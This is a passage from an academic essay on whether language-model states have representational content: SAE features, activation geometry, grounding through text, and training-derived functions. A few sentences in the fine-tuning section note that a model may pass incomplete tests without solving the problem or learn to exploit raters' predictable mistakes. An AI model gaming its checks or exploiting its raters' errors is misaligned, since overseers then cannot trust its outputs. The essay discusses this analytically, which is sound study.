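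The number of vehicles depends partly on the researcher's choices. Williams and colleagues discuss "feature splitting", in which different experimental choices yield more or fewer features, with no principled way to decide between them. Suppose a model has one direction for each of 50 countries and one for each of four kinds of place, such as city or river. An SAE with enough features might learn 200, one for each combination, instead of the 54 the model uses. Training an SAE to keep few features active encourages this, because each place then needs one active feature instead of two.

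The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them. Paulo and Belrose concluded that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the space of activations, not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

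Gerasimov and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the older model GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. Unrelated directions in such a large space are usually close to 90 degrees apart, so they would rarely pass this test. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none.

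Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio meant to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable features more often responded to superficial patterns, such as parts of words or punctuation. Together, though, they covered much the same part of the activation space in each SAE, and each SAE divided it up differently, just as two people can describe the same plane with different axes. In these cases, the subspace is a better candidate for the vehicle of content than any one direction in it.

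A recurring feature could still be a product of the method. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although they accounted for about 71 percent of the variance. They also compared SAEs trained on real activations with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had constrained to random values. The random versions did about as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), predicting properties from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

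High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a network's own vehicles. But an SAE's failure to find vehicles is not strong evidence that there are none, since the artificial data had definite features and most of the SAEs missed them.

### Curved manifolds

Some contents may not fit on a straight line. Suppose a network places the days of the week around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is near the centre of the circle and does not clearly belong to any day, whereas the midpoint of the shorter arc lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, as it should. The natural vehicle would then be a position on the circle. Researchers call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold.

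An SAE might cover such a circle with several separate directions, and another SAE might put them in different places. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bhalla and colleagues that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid SAE descriptions. If so, we should expect some disagreement between SAEs.

The best evidence for a manifold would come from interventions. If moving a vector along the curve changes the output in an orderly way, but moving it straight across does not, the network is sensitive to the curve. Without such tests, manifolds are too easy to find, since some curve will pass through any finite set of points. The post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* takes this approach, reproducing a 2026 paper by Sarfati and colleagues on the geometry of language models' posteriors, the probabilities they assign after receiving evidence. It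 argues that steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activation vectors) works better when it respects this geometry.

### Relations between vectors

Attention heads add another kind of candidate, because they compare the vectors of different tokens. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains, a head computes a score for how relevant each token is to each other token, and uses the scores to decide how much information to move between them. If we leave out a scaling factor, the score for tokens i and j is

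sᵢⱼ = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ),

where the head's weights W_Q and W_K pick out what it compares. The head then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If a token can attend to only two others, with scores of 2 and 0, it takes 88 percent of its information from the first and 12 percent from the second.

In *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), Mallory argues that we should not expect a network to have only one kind of vehicle or one format (a way of structuring vehicles). A natural language has words that refer to things, sentences that can be true, and ways of marking a question or a command. Mallory suggests that language models similarly carry content both in directions and in the distances between vectors that attention heads compute.

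Mallory distinguishes three formats. In a nominal format, relations between the vehicles mean nothing, as with the arbitrary numbers that some methods assign to tokens. In an analogue format, the vehicles' structure mirrors something in the world. Structural representation also requires computations that use the relations between the vehicles to deal with the relations between the things represented. Vectors for cities are analogue if they form a map, but the distance between the vectors for Paris and Berlin represents the distance between the cities only if some computation uses it that way.

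Mallory thinks attention is powerful because it provides operations that respond to relations between vectors. Two vectors in any network may stand in an informative relation, but the relation is useless unless some operation responds to it. A recurrent network, an older design that reads text one word at a time, compresses what it has read into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of separate words. An attention head compares the vectors of every pair of tokens it can access.

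In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley rejects the distinction between the last two formats and argues that a map is the same kind of representation as a thermometer, but with more dimensions. Mallory accepts Maley's point that two vehicles in the same system can have the same content, but rejects this claim about maps. Adding dimensions to a medium does not add operations that are sensitive to them. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo also distinguish formats by computation, specifically by the transformations a vehicle can undergo, and they too expect a variety of formats.

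Mallory makes a good case that relations can be vehicles but does not show which ones are. "Distance" is also a loose description of what a head computes. W_Q and W_K may discard most of each vector, and the score from Paris to Berlin can differ from the score from Berlin to Paris, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. The contrast with recurrent networks may also be a matter of degree, since ordinary layers could learn to approximate a comparison between two items stored in one vector.

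### Weights

Weights stay the same whatever the input, so they cannot represent that the current sentence is about Los Angeles. They might still store the fact that Los Angeles is in California. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, similarly places anything task-specific in the residual stream and holds that if the weights represent anything, it is something general that the model learned from its training text. Mallory also distinguishes the content stored in weights from the content of activation vectors.

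It is hard to say which weights store a given fact. One weight can contribute to many outputs, and swapping two units in a layer along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing what the network does. The vehicle would have to be some larger pattern. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, roughly a causal structure that explains a range of behaviour. This could give researchers a way to look for such patterns. But a structure can make a network follow a rule without representing the rule, so tacit knowledge may not meet the five criteria for content.

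### Are vehicles real?

Neuroscientists face a similar choice. Some philosophers are realists about vehicles even though they hold that content depends partly on our explanatory interests, as Shea does, or is only a gloss, as Frances Egan does. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace (2025) argues that this realism depends on finding the same pattern of activity again, in other brains or with other tools. But no two patterns are exactly alike, so researchers must decide which differences to ignore, and they average or smooth their recordings until the patterns match. Mace accepts this as good scientific practice but points out that the brain itself may not use the resulting pattern.

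Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, separates two problems in identifying the vehicle of a memory. First, candidates have blurry boundaries, which often depend on the measuring instrument. Second, there are several rival candidates, since the vehicle might be a group of neurons, the connections between them, or molecules inside them. Experiments cannot easily decide between these because an intervention in a brain changes many things at once.

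Networks largely remove that last obstacle, because anyone with a copy of Llama-2 can record every activation, change one, and run the same sentence again. The two problems remain. All 96 SAEs had the same access to GPT-2, yet some of the features they identified differed. Where a feature begins and ends depends on how many features the researcher allows and on how similar two directions must be to count as the same. Directions, subspaces and manifolds are rival candidates for what carries content, and a complete record of the activations does not determine how to divide them up.

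In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies argue against Egan's view that vehicles are real but their content lies outside scientific theory. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with what they suppose it represents, and then revise the vehicle and the content together. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan cannot keep content out of the theory. Probing also relies on a supposed content, since a search for a latitude direction starts from a list of latitudes. SAEs need no such list, but researchers often judge them by whether people can interpret the results. Vehicles can still be real, because an intervention on a proposed vehicle can fail to have the predicted effect, whatever led the researcher to propose it.

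Mace favours pragmatism about vehicles. Williams and colleagues take a related view, doubting that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge each decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. This view can be realist, since a country really does have both provinces and river basins, and which division matters depends on the question. But usefulness cannot be the only test, because random directions do about as well as learned ones on the scores that Korznikov and colleagues examined.

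Networks therefore meet the vehicle criterion in the sense that matters most for testing, because a researcher can specify a direction or subspace exactly, and others can find it and change it. Researchers often cannot show that this direction or subspace is the only correct choice. In the city case, the evidence for a plane in Llama-2's activation space is better than the evidence for separate latitude and longitude directions within it. A linear probe trained on coordinates rotated by 45 degrees would have found different directions in the same plane and fitted just as well overall.

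## Whether information received through human data can be about the world

Even if the plane of place names in Llama-2's activation space is a vehicle of representation, cities have affected it only through text that people wrote. In the frog, by contrast, the causal links that the standard account requires run from the fly through light to the retina. Philosophers disagree about whether a state that cities affect only through text can be about cities, or only about words.

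### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known argument for the sceptical answer in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns from form alone does not get enough evidence to learn that relation.

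Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate desert islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", a reply B often gave. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, which output "You're not going to get away with this!"

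Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that newer models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the humans might never notice the switch, but the octopus's messages still seem to have no meaning of their own, so good replies do not settle whether the messages have meaning. Bender and Koller also mention that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. This does not settle the question either, because most people could not tell enriched uranium from ordinary uranium by looking, and they can still think about it.

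Bender and Koller were writing about understanding a language, which takes more than an internal state with content. But their story raises a similar doubt about content, since it is unclear how anything inside the octopus could be about coconuts if the octopus only ever received signals.

### From a coconut to an activation

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) describes the causal chain from the world to a language model's internal states. Things and events shape what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training data. Training on that data shapes the weights, and the weights shape the network's internal states. Some information is lost at almost every link.

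Suppose a woman on a beach sees a coconut fall into the water and drift away. The light that reaches her carries information about its size, colour and path, but not about how much milk is in it. She writes, "The coconut floated out to sea." Her sentence records the kind of object and what it did, but omits nearly everything else, including which coconut it was. A training corpus may then copy the sentence without her name, the date or the beach, and tokenisation turns it into a row of numbers. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, identify tokenisation, dataset construction and generalisation during training as points where this process can go wrong. Training usually leaves no separate trace of her sentence. It adjusts the weights to fit patterns that many sentences share, such as the tendency of coconuts to float. When someone later asks about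 coconuts, the weights and the question together produce an activation vector.

This route can give the vector information about coconuts in general, but hardly any about the one that fell. If a user describes a particular coconut in the prompt, information about it can reach the vector more directly.

A simple calculation shows how much information about the world might survive in human data. In this example, a writer answers a long list of yes-or-no questions about plants, and the right answer to half of them is "yes". The writer judges 95 percent of the questions correctly and records each judgement accurately 90 percent of the time, and a state in a network matches the record 80 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the record is right 86 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1) and the state matches the facts 72 percent of the time (0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.2). That falls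 well short of the certainty Dretske required, but it satisfies Shea's weaker condition because 72 percent is higher than the base rate of 50 percent.

Once a link in a chain loses information about the plants, no later link in that chain can restore it. But a corpus contains many chains. If five writers are each right 86 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 98 percent of the time. A corpus can therefore carry more information about coconuts than any single sentence in it. The advantage shrinks when writers copy each other's mistakes, as they often do on the internet.

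### The world's imprint on text

Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on this chain in their reply to the octopus thought experiment. They argue that text bears what they call the world's imprint, because the things people write about influence what they write. This imprint extends to the form of language. The order of clauses tends to follow the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words for similar colours may occur together more often than words for dissimilar ones. Human learners also depend on intermediaries. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post gives the examples of quarks and ancient cities, which people learn about from testimony, diagrams, instruments and books.

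This is a good answer to the claim that the octopus receives no information about coconuts. If coconuts sank, A and B would have sent different messages, and the octopus would have ended up in different states. This is the kind of dependence that Dretske required.

The chain also helps with a problem that relations between words cannot solve. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so coherence cannot determine which one fits our world. On a second pair of islands, people might use the word "coconut" for another fruit that looks and behaves differently but happens to produce exactly the same messages. An octopus there would be in the same internal states as the first one, but those states would carry information about the other fruit. Neither octopus could tell which situation it was in, but on a causal theory it doesn't need to,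 because the history of the signals determines which fruit its states carry information about.

### The sensorigraph

Some readers will think that what the octopus lacks is sight and touch. Coelho Mollo and Millière test this idea with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers use the recordings to train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from an earlier part. It learns how the sight of a coconut is related to its weight in the hand, the sound of its name and the movements of opening it. Eventually it can generate recordings that nobody can distinguish from real ones.

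The S-model learns from detailed sensory recordings, but its training resembles Llama-2's. Both networks learn to predict the next item in a record of people's dealings with the world, and neither has interacted with the world directly. Linking a word to images and sensations connects it to more internal states, but doesn't explain what makes those states about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that rich sensory data are neither sufficient nor necessary for reference. They think the two datasets differ in degree, since the recordings contain much more information about the world than text does.

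Their conclusion seems right as far as sensory richness goes, but the two datasets also differ in kind. What someone writes about a coconut normally depends on what they believe, while the light entering their eyes does not, although beliefs affect where people look. Someone who mistakes a coconut for a cannonball will write "cannonball", but the recording will still show a coconut. So although the S-model's information is second-hand, much of it has not passed through anyone's judgement.

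### Absent, past and fictional things

In a footnote, Williams considers an indirect relation like the one in the coconut example. A state in a language model might correlate with the word "coconut", and the word with coconuts near the speaker. He sees a significant hurdle, because people so often talk about things that are absent, past, future, merely possible or fictional. The word "coconut" in a novel or a shopping list, for example, is little evidence of whether a coconut was nearby.

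Information received through human data is probably not enough for content about what is present here and now. The frog's R can mean that there is food here now because flies tend to be present when it occurs. Nothing in Llama-2's training ties the word "coconut" to the presence of a coconut in this way. At most, a prompt could supply the connection for the length of a conversation.

The evidence about cities depends on a different correlation. The difference between the vectors for Oslo and Lima matches the difference in their latitudes, and this can hold even if most people who wrote about the two cities were elsewhere. Oslo can affect atlases, timetables and travellers' letters from a distance. Past events also leave records. Future and fictional things are harder to account for because they have not caused any text. A text about next year's harvest can still depend on present conditions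 that will also affect the harvest, but texts about Pegasus share no such common cause with Pegasus.

The blogger anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies that text statistics do distinguish the two kinds of horse, since texts mention Pegasus alongside mythology and racehorses alongside zoology. A model can detect this difference, but without tools or other outside help it has no independent way to check which horses exist. The reply works only as long as writers treat real and imaginary things differently, so the text would contain no sign of a hoax that had fooled every writer.

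### Representations of representations

The hoax suggests a more general objection. In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Coelho Mollo says that a theory for networks has to show that their states can represent the world, and not just human representations of it. Otherwise, the states of a language model would map how certain groups of people represent things, and explanations that appeal to those states would differ fundamentally from explanations in cognitive science.

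Williams has a useful example, though he introduces it to ask what task a language model performs. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that answered "Warsaw" before the move will still answer "Warsaw". Its state continues to match what people believe and write, and no longer matches the fact. Once we know what the text says, learning how the world is tells us nothing more about the state:

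P(R | T, W) = P(R | T),

where R is the state, T the text and W the condition of the world. It is tempting to conclude that R represents the text, or the beliefs behind it.

But a similar equation holds for the frog, where T is the image on its retina and W is the fly, and none of the selection-based theories implies that the frog's state represents the image. The objection needs a further reason why text is a worse intermediary than a retinal image.

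The best candidate is that text already has content of its own. We can judge a state shaped by a false sentence against what people say or against the world, and it may be right by the first standard and wrong by the second. Floridi and colleagues use something close to the first standard to define hallucination. A model hallucinates, on their definition, when its answer contains a proposition that an idealised person could not have drawn from reliable human content, so a falsehood that the content supports does not count. They conclude that language models get around the problem of connecting symbols to the world, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already connected.

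Models trained on human data lack unmediated access to the world, but it does not follow that their states are about human representations. A pupil who copies a map of Paris from an atlas has drawn a map of Paris, not of the atlas. By contrast, a table showing how many people believe that the Earth is flat is about people's beliefs. Both documents depend on human representations, so that dependence cannot explain why one is about a city and the other about beliefs. They differ in what they are about because people made them for different purposes and use them differently.

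### The analogy with testimony

Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as a further link in a chain of testimony. Most people have never come across enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. A person who reads about uranium, though, has handled metal, lifted heavy things and seen rocks, so a book can explain the unfamiliar word using words the reader can already apply to things. Language models have no such experience, and Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in their post that complete dependence on intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case.

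The reader's other contact with the world helps them understand the book and sometimes check it, but the causal link to uranium comes from the book. Someone who doubts that coconuts float can throw one into the sea, while a model with only text can compare what different writers say. These are large advantages, but a state can carry information without them. The analogy with testimony therefore supports the claim that information can reach a network through other people. It gives much less support to the claim that the information becomes content when it arrives, because in every human case the recipient already has contentful states.

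A network may also not receive testimony at all. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer because the model inherits them from its training text, much as people inherit names from each other. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises this kind of reply by saying that we can refer to Peano and the Andromeda galaxy because our community has a history of using their names. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) objects that Koch misunderstands how training uses internet posts, which it processes as data, whereas a listener takes what a speaker says as a statement about someone. The later version, *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, still allows that a model's outputs can be true or false.

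Even if Koch is right, his argument is mainly about words. A photocopy of an encyclopedia entry on Einstein refers to him, though nothing inside the photocopier does. Rhee makes the related point that a chain of uses can explain why a name still has its referent, but not how a network selects and combines what it has learned about that referent. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) adds that many people can share one name. The vector for "Muhammad" may have no dominant cause, or its dominant cause may be a famous boxer even when the model is giving a customer named Muhammad his credit score. This is a strong objection to giving each name a single fixed vector, but a weaker one to using activation vectors, which change with the surrounding text and could differ between the boxer and the customer.

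### Photographs and robots

People decide what to photograph and how to label the images that classifiers learn from, but a photograph of a dog shows the dog's shape even if the photographer thought it was a wolf. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant in a note that images may give more direct access to properties such as shape. They still consider CLIP, a model that learned from images and text, a poor candidate for reference, because its training lacked the kind of learning that could give its states functions concerning the world. On their view, a network that takes in pixels may represent nothing beyond patterns of pixels.

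Adding a robot body does not automatically help either. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model breaks an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller carries them out. The success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the language model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. RT-2 and OpenVLA differ because their developers trained the network itself to turn images and instructions into movements.

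Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post gives Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as current examples. These models learn from combinations of images, language, records of the robot's own posture, sequences of actions and descriptions of tasks. When a robot controlled by one of these models reaches for a cup, the cup's position affects what the camera receives, the network's states affect the arm, and the arm changes what the camera receives next. If the network gets the position wrong, the gripper misses the cup, regardless of what people have written about cups.

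| System | How a coconut can affect its states | What changes if people mistake the coconut for something else |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | Through what people write | The text, and so the states |
| Image classifier | Through light and a camera | Labels, but not the image |
| S-model | Through recordings of people's senses | What people say and do, but not the light they receive |
| SayCan's language model | Through text | The text, and so the states |
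| Robot-trained model | Through cameras and sensors, also while it moves the coconut | Instructions and demonstrations, but not whether a grasp succeeds |

Direct contact thus adds information about particular objects that are present now, and a source of correction that does not depend on human opinion. It adds less during training if a robot model learns only by imitating recorded actions. Such a model resembles the S-model until someone connects it to a robot, and even then a failed grasp will not change its weights unless training continues. Robot-trained models are still the closest of these systems to the animals for which philosophers developed the standard account. The strongest form of the representations-of-representations objection also does not apply to them, because some of their information has never been in human words or judgements.

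### What the information criterion leaves undecided

Text models can meet the information criterion, at least for general facts and for comparisons such as the relative positions of cities. But a state that carries information about coconuts also carries information about the word "coconut" and about what writers believe.

We cannot tell from the strength of the correlations which of these the state represents. In the example with one writer, the state matches the record more often than the facts, 80 percent of the time against 72. With five writers, a state that always followed the majority would match the facts more often than it matched any one writer, 98 percent against 87, but it would match the majority opinion every time. The same state could belong to a system for answering questions about plants or to one for reporting what people believe about them. When the majority is wrong, the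 state would be wrong in the first system and correct in the second, although it carries the same information in both.

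## Whether training gives a network's states a function

On the standard account, selection determines a system's function, but natural selection has never acted on a language model. Training is the obvious substitute because it changes a network in response to success and failure. Whether training can also give a network functions depends on what it preserves in the network and why.

### What gradient descent keeps

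A network with two inputs, two weights and one output is enough to show the principle:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Suppose a network has to sort edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The target s is 1 for an edible mushroom and −1 for a poisonous one. The input x₁ always equals s, and the input x₂ is random noise that averages 0 and is independent of s. Both weights start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the loss is ½(y − s)², where y is the network's output.

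For each mushroom, gradient descent changes the weights by

Δw₁ = −0.1 (y − s) x₁ and Δw₂ = −0.1 (y − s) x₂.

Because y starts at 0, Δw₁ is 0.1·s·x₁ and Δw₂ is 0.1·s·x₂. Since x₁ equals s, Δw₁ is 0.1 for every mushroom. Δw₂ is positive for some mushrooms and negative for others, and averages 0. The average update therefore moves w₁ to 0.1 and leaves w₂ at 0. w₁ reaches 0.19 on the second step and 0.271 on the third, and passes 0.99 on the 44th.

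The link from x₁ to the output grows because x₁ carries information about s. If x₁ matched s for only 80 percent of mushrooms, the first update would average 0.06, and if it matched for half, the update would average 0. The standard account's third condition requires this sort of explanation, in which the correlation between a state and a condition explains why the system has or uses the state. In a deep network, the same calculation runs backward through the layers, so the change in a weight that feeds an inner unit depends on how that unit affects the loss through later layers.

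A link can also survive training without having helped reduce the loss. If an input is always 0 during training, gradient descent alone never changes its weight, whatever the starting value. Biologists, by contrast, expect mutations to break down a trait that no longer does anything. Many engineers add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a link lasts only if it keeps reducing the loss. Even then, anyone who credits a state with a function has to show that training kept it because of what it does, not just that it was there at the end.

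### Selection, learning or neither

Training differs from natural selection in several ways. It usually involves one network, which has no offspring, and gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight rather than selecting among weights that happen to vary. In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, Garson (2016) describes the traditional theory of functions, on which a trait has a function only if it helped its bearers reproduce. Nothing in the mushroom network reproduces, so its links have no functions on that theory.

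Garson's own theory also allows for differential retention, in which a trait helps its bearer last longer than others in the same population. In *Functions and Populations* (2024), Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of persisting or reproducing. This definition excludes rocks on a beach that wear away at different speeds without affecting each other.

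The links in the mushroom network are like the rocks, because x₁ and x₂ are unrelated and neither weight affects the other's average update. If the inputs were correlated, each link would reduce the error left for the other to correct, and a strong link could stop a weaker one from growing. Inputs inside real networks are often correlated, so many links in those networks compete. Still, a weight that shrinks to 0.01 still exists, and it is a stretch to treat weights as individuals that survive or disappear when they only change in size.

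The question does not arise on Shea's theory, because learning from feedback can stabilise an outcome in a single individual. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes this as relaxing many of the evolutionary commitments of older theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even supporters of those older theories usually accept either natural selection or a similar process as a source of functions.

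In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Coelho Mollo considers it unclear whether training is genuine learning, or at least the kind that can give a network's states functions. The fact that engineers choose the loss is a weak reason for doubt, because a sniffer dog learns even though its trainer chooses what earns it a treat. A better reason is that the dog enjoys the treat, whereas a network does not benefit from a low loss. However, Shea's theory does not seem to require such a benefit. It uses a system's history to explain its current behavior, and past errors explain a network's weights just as well as past treats explain a dog's habits.

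The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that one could trace a language model's purposes back to gradient descent, then to the people who designed it, and then to evolution. But it says a theory of meaning does not need to include this chain.

Engineers' intentions are another possible source of functions. But engineers do not know what most internal states do, and the philosopher C. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks therefore have no functions of this kind. Iwan Williams disagrees in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), using the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater because some of its minerals form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming them because that is how they contributed to what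 the concrete was for. Likewise, on this view, when people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, a state inside it has the function of carrying information about cities if that is how it contributes to the answers.

Williams calls these deployment functions, and they do not depend on whether training counts as selection. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar claim about whole systems, arguing in Millikan's terms that ChatGPT's designers gave it the proper function of producing true sentences relevant to a query.

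### A popular falsehood

Training could confer functions that concern only text. Take the false belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and suppose that 70 percent of the sentences about this in a training corpus say that it is visible and 30 percent say that it is not. In pre-training, the stage of next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Treating each claim as a single token, a model that gives the falsehood a probability of q has an average loss of

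L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A model that gave the falsehood a probability of 5 percent would have a loss of 2.11. So a model succeeds in pre-training by giving the falsehood a probability of 70 percent.

Under a norm of accuracy, the same prediction is an error. If a true answer earns 1 point and a false one earns 0, a model that gives the false answer with probability q scores 1 − q on average. The model that matched the corpus scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.95. Training on this score pushes q toward 0, however common the falsehood is in the corpus.

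Fine-tuning on human preferences applies this norm only indirectly. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Further training then moves the language model toward answers with high predicted scores, while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour. A standard formula for the reward model is

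P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If 90 percent of raters know the truth about the Great Wall and choose accordingly, the true answer scores 2.2 higher than the false one. If 60 percent of them believe the falsehood, the false answer scores 0.4 higher, and fine-tuning makes it even more likely than it was after pre-training.

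Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces the raters with an automatic check. A computer tests a program the model wrote, or substitutes the model's solution into an equation, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. But tests can be incomplete, so training may keep states that help the model pass the tests without solving the problem. Most facts also cannot be checked this way. A question about the Great Wall would need an answer key, and the reward would then depend on what the key's author believed.

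Williams distinguishes the stages in much the same way. Pre-training stabilises probable continuations, while RLHF selects outputs for being semantically appropriate, which can include being true. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* rejects this contrast and describes fine-tuning as more next-token prediction on specialised data, where human feedback at most determines which completion counts as correct. That description fits instruction tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers, but not RLHF or training on checkable answers, in which the model is scored on answers it generates itself and no sample text determines the correct next token.

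### The argument for functions that involve the world

In the final version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that through training, a model's states can acquire functions that involve the world. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from its ultimate functions. A model can succeed or fail at predicting the next token whatever the world is like. Its ultimate functions are broader goals that it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing things accurately.

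Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns fine-tuning on preferences. Suppose judges rank pairs of answers solely by which has more truth and less falsehood, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Some internal states help produce these answers because they carry information about the world, so training selects them for that reason. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying that information. A state can have this function even when the model gets its facts wrong, because the function sets a standard that the state can fail to meet. They think training for helpfulness and harmlessness also involves the world, since whether advice helps someone depends on more than its wording.

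In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and that models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether they mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and being impressive are separate matters, since many simple animals have contentful states.

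Their reply seems right, but if fine-tuning is so marginal that it affects only a few of a model's states, the rest get no functions from it, just as the idle weight in the mushroom network got none from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this by restricting their conclusion to subjects on which fine-tuning emphasised factual accuracy.

A second, more tentative argument concerns pre-training alone. The same fact can appear in many sentences. If 100 facts can each be phrased in the same 1,000 ways, a network could store all 100,000 sentences, or store the facts and phrasings separately as 1,100 items. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this creates pressure toward states that track the conditions behind the text, since such states make prediction more efficient. They consider this most plausible in formally constrained domains such as board games, where a model trained on game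 records can develop states that match the board.

Games are a favourable case because the legal next moves in an accurate record depend on where the pieces really are. What people write about the Great Wall depends on what they believe about it, so a state that tracks their beliefs predicts the text better than one that tracks the facts.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a function while it processes a prompt, such as one that pairs colour words with numerical codes for the colours. This is the weakest part of their case, because no weights change and it is doubtful whether one pass through a network can select anything.

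### Facts or raters' opinions

The judges in the main argument rank answers by truth, but real judges can rank them only by what they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states toward human beliefs.

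A change to the mushroom network shows when this worry is justified. Suppose the target is now whether a rater thinks a mushroom is edible, and the rater goes entirely by colour, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. Let x₁ match the fact, as before, and let x₂ match the colour and therefore the rater's opinion. The first average update moves w₁ to 0.08 and w₂ to 0.1. Both links grow for a while, and w₁ reaches about 0.35. But colour predicts the target perfectly, so w₂ continues toward 1 and w₁ shrinks to less than 0.01 after 200 steps, by which point training has replaced the link to the fact with a link to the rater's opinion.

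If the network has no access to colour, w₁ settles at 0.8, and the fact is the best guide the network has to the rater's opinion. So it matters whether a network can predict its raters' mistakes. It can predict popular falsehoods, because its training text is full of them, but not careless slips.

Something similar happened with Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners, and that he failed when they did not know the answer. The questioners' expectations predicted the reward better than the sums did.

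Perhaps even the network without access to colour represents the rater's opinion, since the reward depends directly on the opinion, and on the fact only because raters are usually right. But this reasoning also applies to a rat that learns where to find food. A signal in the rat's brain changes its neural connections, and the food affects this learning only because it normally produces the signal. Few people would conclude that the rat represents the signal rather than the food's location. The signal's function is to register food, just as the function of raters told to check facts is to register accuracy. If so, training can reward accuracy through fallible raters, although a network may also learn to exploit their mistakes. Giving raters more time and better sources would make mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones could still be predictable.

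*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) objects more broadly that nothing guarantees that language models represent the world, because people can distort the truth in both the training data and the feedback. However, the standard account requires only that a state's correlation with the fact help explain why training kept that state.

### Borrowed contact with the world

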